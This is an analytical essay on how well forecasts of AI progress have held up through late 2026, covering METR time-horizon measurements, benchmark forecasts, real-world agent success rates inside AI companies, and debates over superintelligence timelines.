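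Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. His cautious dates for robots and driverless cars have held up well. Most of them name a year before which something will not happen, such as 2030 for the general availability of dexterous robot hands, so only an early arrival can refute them. His predictions about deep learning are more doubtful. He judged that his prediction of critical press coverage had come true, but the technology journalists were criticising went on to produce large language models. He had also expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and later counted language models as that, although they are deep neural networks themselves.

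Marcus's record is better on forecasts about messy work than on those about problems whose answers can be checked. In spring 2025, people were predicting that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks lasting over an hour. Marcus correctly dismissed this in *The latest AI scaling graph*. A year later, OpenAI's agents were completing less than a quarter of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. But in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The progress came, and Schmidt was one of the few people who had predicted it.

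### Grading AI 2027

The most detailed forecast from the enthusiasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating programming, then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, a distinction that many readers missed.

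Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take 37 months at 65% of the pace and arrive in May 2028. At 75% it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. Either delay would be around a year rather than decades.

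The percentage averages predictions about very different things. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories would already have given 75% in February. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure, even though the higher one made their forecast look better.

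### What forecasting panels expected

Todd mainly argues that almost everyone else's forecasts of AI progress were too slow. He compares the predictions of a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, including his own, with later results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a similar comparison for a survey taken around the start of 2025. The table combines both comparisons and adds the survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which Lifland and Kokotajlo report.

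| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% by end of 2025 (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% by end of 2025 (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% by end of 2025 (survey median) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by end of 2025 (survey median) | 81% |
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
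| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting political events, and Todd finds that they underestimated AI the most. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. Good forecasters should be wrong about once in 43 times when they give an event a 2.3% chance, so a single miss would mean little, but Todd reports a series of them.

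His "almost everyone" is still an overstatement. Epoch AI notes that the survey's median forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath and too high for SWE-bench Verified. The survey came just after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which may have made respondents readier to expect another jump. Todd also says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that they were right. The underestimates were of test scores and AI companies' sales.

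### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An American foundation offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. The researchers' median answer was about 2054.

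AI solved one of them 21 months later, in September 2026, when OpenAI's AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds of further open problems. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Others have since verified the proof by computer. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

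The survey's respondents knew the technology better than almost anyone, yet their forecast was off by 28 years. In older surveys, researchers gave very different dates for logically similar questions. Both results are good reasons to distrust expert medians about AI, which may be too early or too late. The respondents' other dates are not necessarily as far off, because mathematics suits these systems unusually well, as a computer can check a formal proof.

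Errors got through in proofs that nobody had checked this way. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

### How a time horizon works

Much of the current argument about AI's abilities uses a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR began by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software and none longer than about eight hours. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model's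 success rate is 50%.

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours. In the simplest version of such a curve, its success rate is

success rate = h / (h + t)

where h is the horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. This gives the following rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
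| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same model has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 95% horizon of about six minutes. A headline saying that AI "can do two-hour tasks" omits these figures. Marcus rightly complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody had data for 95% or 99%. The two hours also refer to how long a person takes to do the task, which the model may finish in ten minutes.

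The time horizons METR measures have grown fast, from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours, Cotra's first guess was too low and her second looks high, though METR had changed its set of tasks in between.

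These estimates are imprecise. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

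An extra minute of human time does not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Developers could also tailor their models to the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only fourteen tasks, mostly on hacking and machine learning, and that descriptions of such tasks are public.

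The choice of field matters more than any of this. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. One METR researcher estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

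### Three disappointments of 2025

In July 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small, but random assignment makes its measurements much better evidence than the programmers' own impressions. The gap between the two is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

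METR repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers. Returning participants took about 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. METR considered this result unreliable because many participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look too small. The early 2025 slowdown was a real finding about the tools and programmers tested, but it was out of date within a year.

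OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of expectation. Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it only slightly better than earlier models, and some preferred the one it replaced. On LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a reader took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, which included a curve reaching four hours by the end of the year. The reader could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025. No model did that year, but by Todd's account one passed three hours in April 2026, about seven times GPT-5's figure.

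Some observers recognised at the time that GPT-5 was in line with the trend, even though it fell short of its publicity. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up by about half, though there had been no great jump.

Also in August, newspapers reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from a report by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project, based on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 managers and a review of public announcements. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into regular use with a clear benefit. The 95% therefore included organisations that had never run a pilot, and on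 these figures one pilot in four succeeded. The report counted a tool as successful only if it markedly affected profit or productivity, which few firms can measure within months. The project was also promoting its own approach to AI agents.

Customers still kept buying AI, and sales rose fivefold within a year. This doesn't prove that the buyers profit, because firms may buy AI for fear of falling behind. But the rise would be hard to explain if 19 in 20 pilots had been worthless.

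### What agents complete inside AI companies

The best data on real work come from AI companies themselves, whose researchers hand many tasks to agents. In November 2026, in a second report called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated how often the agents succeeded without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives the figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
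| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers learned which tasks to hand over during the same period, so part of the rise may reflect better choices rather than better agents. Results also varied widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents managed 79% of the checks on models in training but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some researchers complained about the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop", meaning plausible but worthless output.

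These success rates are far below what one would expect from METR's figures. On the simple curve above, a model with a horizon of a working week should complete 93% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%.

Differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work help to explain this. The tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. In ordinary work, a researcher's request may leave out much of what the agent needs to know, depend on a colleague's undocumented code, and have no agreed test of success.

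### Naam's argument and the replies

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong charts. He compares the horizons that models reach inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's tests would give for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times too long for both companies. For the best models of September 2026, the converted benchmark figure is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's real figure of about 12 minutes. He adds that the gap has been widening.

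Naam answers three objections from readers. One is that he had to estimate METR horizons from a different index, which combines the results of many benchmarks and may be a poor guide. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he covers. He replies that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and that it should.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. If nobody can fulfil one request in ten as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon of any length. Real requests surely include some impossible ones, and METR's tasks contain few. OpenAI's measure is also strict in counting a task as unaided only if nobody intervened, whereas a human assistant could normally ask a question or two during a four-hour job.

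A comparison at 50% avoids part of this problem. If we treat the two groups in OpenAI's table as tasks of three and six hours and use the simple curve, both give a horizon of about 54 minutes for March. For October they give 2.6 and 3.2 hours. This is still less than a tenth of a working week, so Naam is right that tests greatly overstate what agents do in practice. But it also means that the horizon doubled every four or five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The calculation is rough, and the change in the mix of tasks affects it, but it suggests that agents' performance on real work is about a year behind their performance on tests and is improving at a similar rate.

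METR published an update on 20 November, a day before Naam's essay. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR and Naam agree on more than his title implies. They differ on how much the checkable tasks reveal about the future, and either could be right, since companies train models mainly on work that a program can mark.

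### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends most on how much each generation of AI helps to build the next. Nobody had measured this until 2026. On 5 November that year, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which had given it access to internal data. Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

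The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed this finding but later doubted it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the gain. He also distrusts the staff polls in which people reported working up to 12 times faster. In the model he uses, even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of their team, which corresponds to working only about 1.3 times faster. His argument against the polls is persuasive, though METR had treated them as very loose evidence. It explains less of the faster improvement itself, and Tadepalli accepts that AI contributed to that improvement.

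An acceleration of 1.9 shows that AI can supply some of the effort, which doubters in the 2010s could still question. It is not yet an explosion, and it leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If so, the rate would keep rising over several generations of models.

### Opinions on superintelligence in late 2026

The computer scientist Cal Newport denies that the leading companies can build a superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote in September that nobody knows how to make one or whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He calls the idea that models will work out the missing steps themselves a way of avoiding technical detail, and traces it back to Good's 1965 paper. That criticism was fair for most of the argument's history, but it is less fair in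 2026, when companies publish figures on what their agents contribute. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, as Newport would expect, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and transform the world at once. He expects self-improvement to be slower, abilities to stay uneven and social change to take longer. But he thinks the good sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale of the forecasts, not their direction, and that none is conclusive. He concludes that sceptics should admit the enthusiasts may be right, and that governments should prepare for that possibility. This seems a reasonable reading of the record since 2022, in which the enthusiasts'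 predicted dates were often wrong by a year or two and their critics' by much more.

Others expect superintelligence soon. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed the top experts at virtually every mental task by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Some of these people are alarmed by their own forecasts. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how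 AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down.

Tadepalli's main objection to the forecast for 2027 is that mastery of AI research would not quickly carry over to other fields. Even a perfect automated researcher would need data from medicine, law or engineering before it could surpass the experts there, and collecting that data takes time. METR's assessment doesn't address this objection, since it covers only AI development. Lifland and colleagues treat the move to other fields as one more milestone in the same kind of research. The poor results on judgement and the two-minute horizon for making coffee support Tadepalli's view, but the 2026 results in mathematics show how suddenly models can master a field once they have a way to practise in it.
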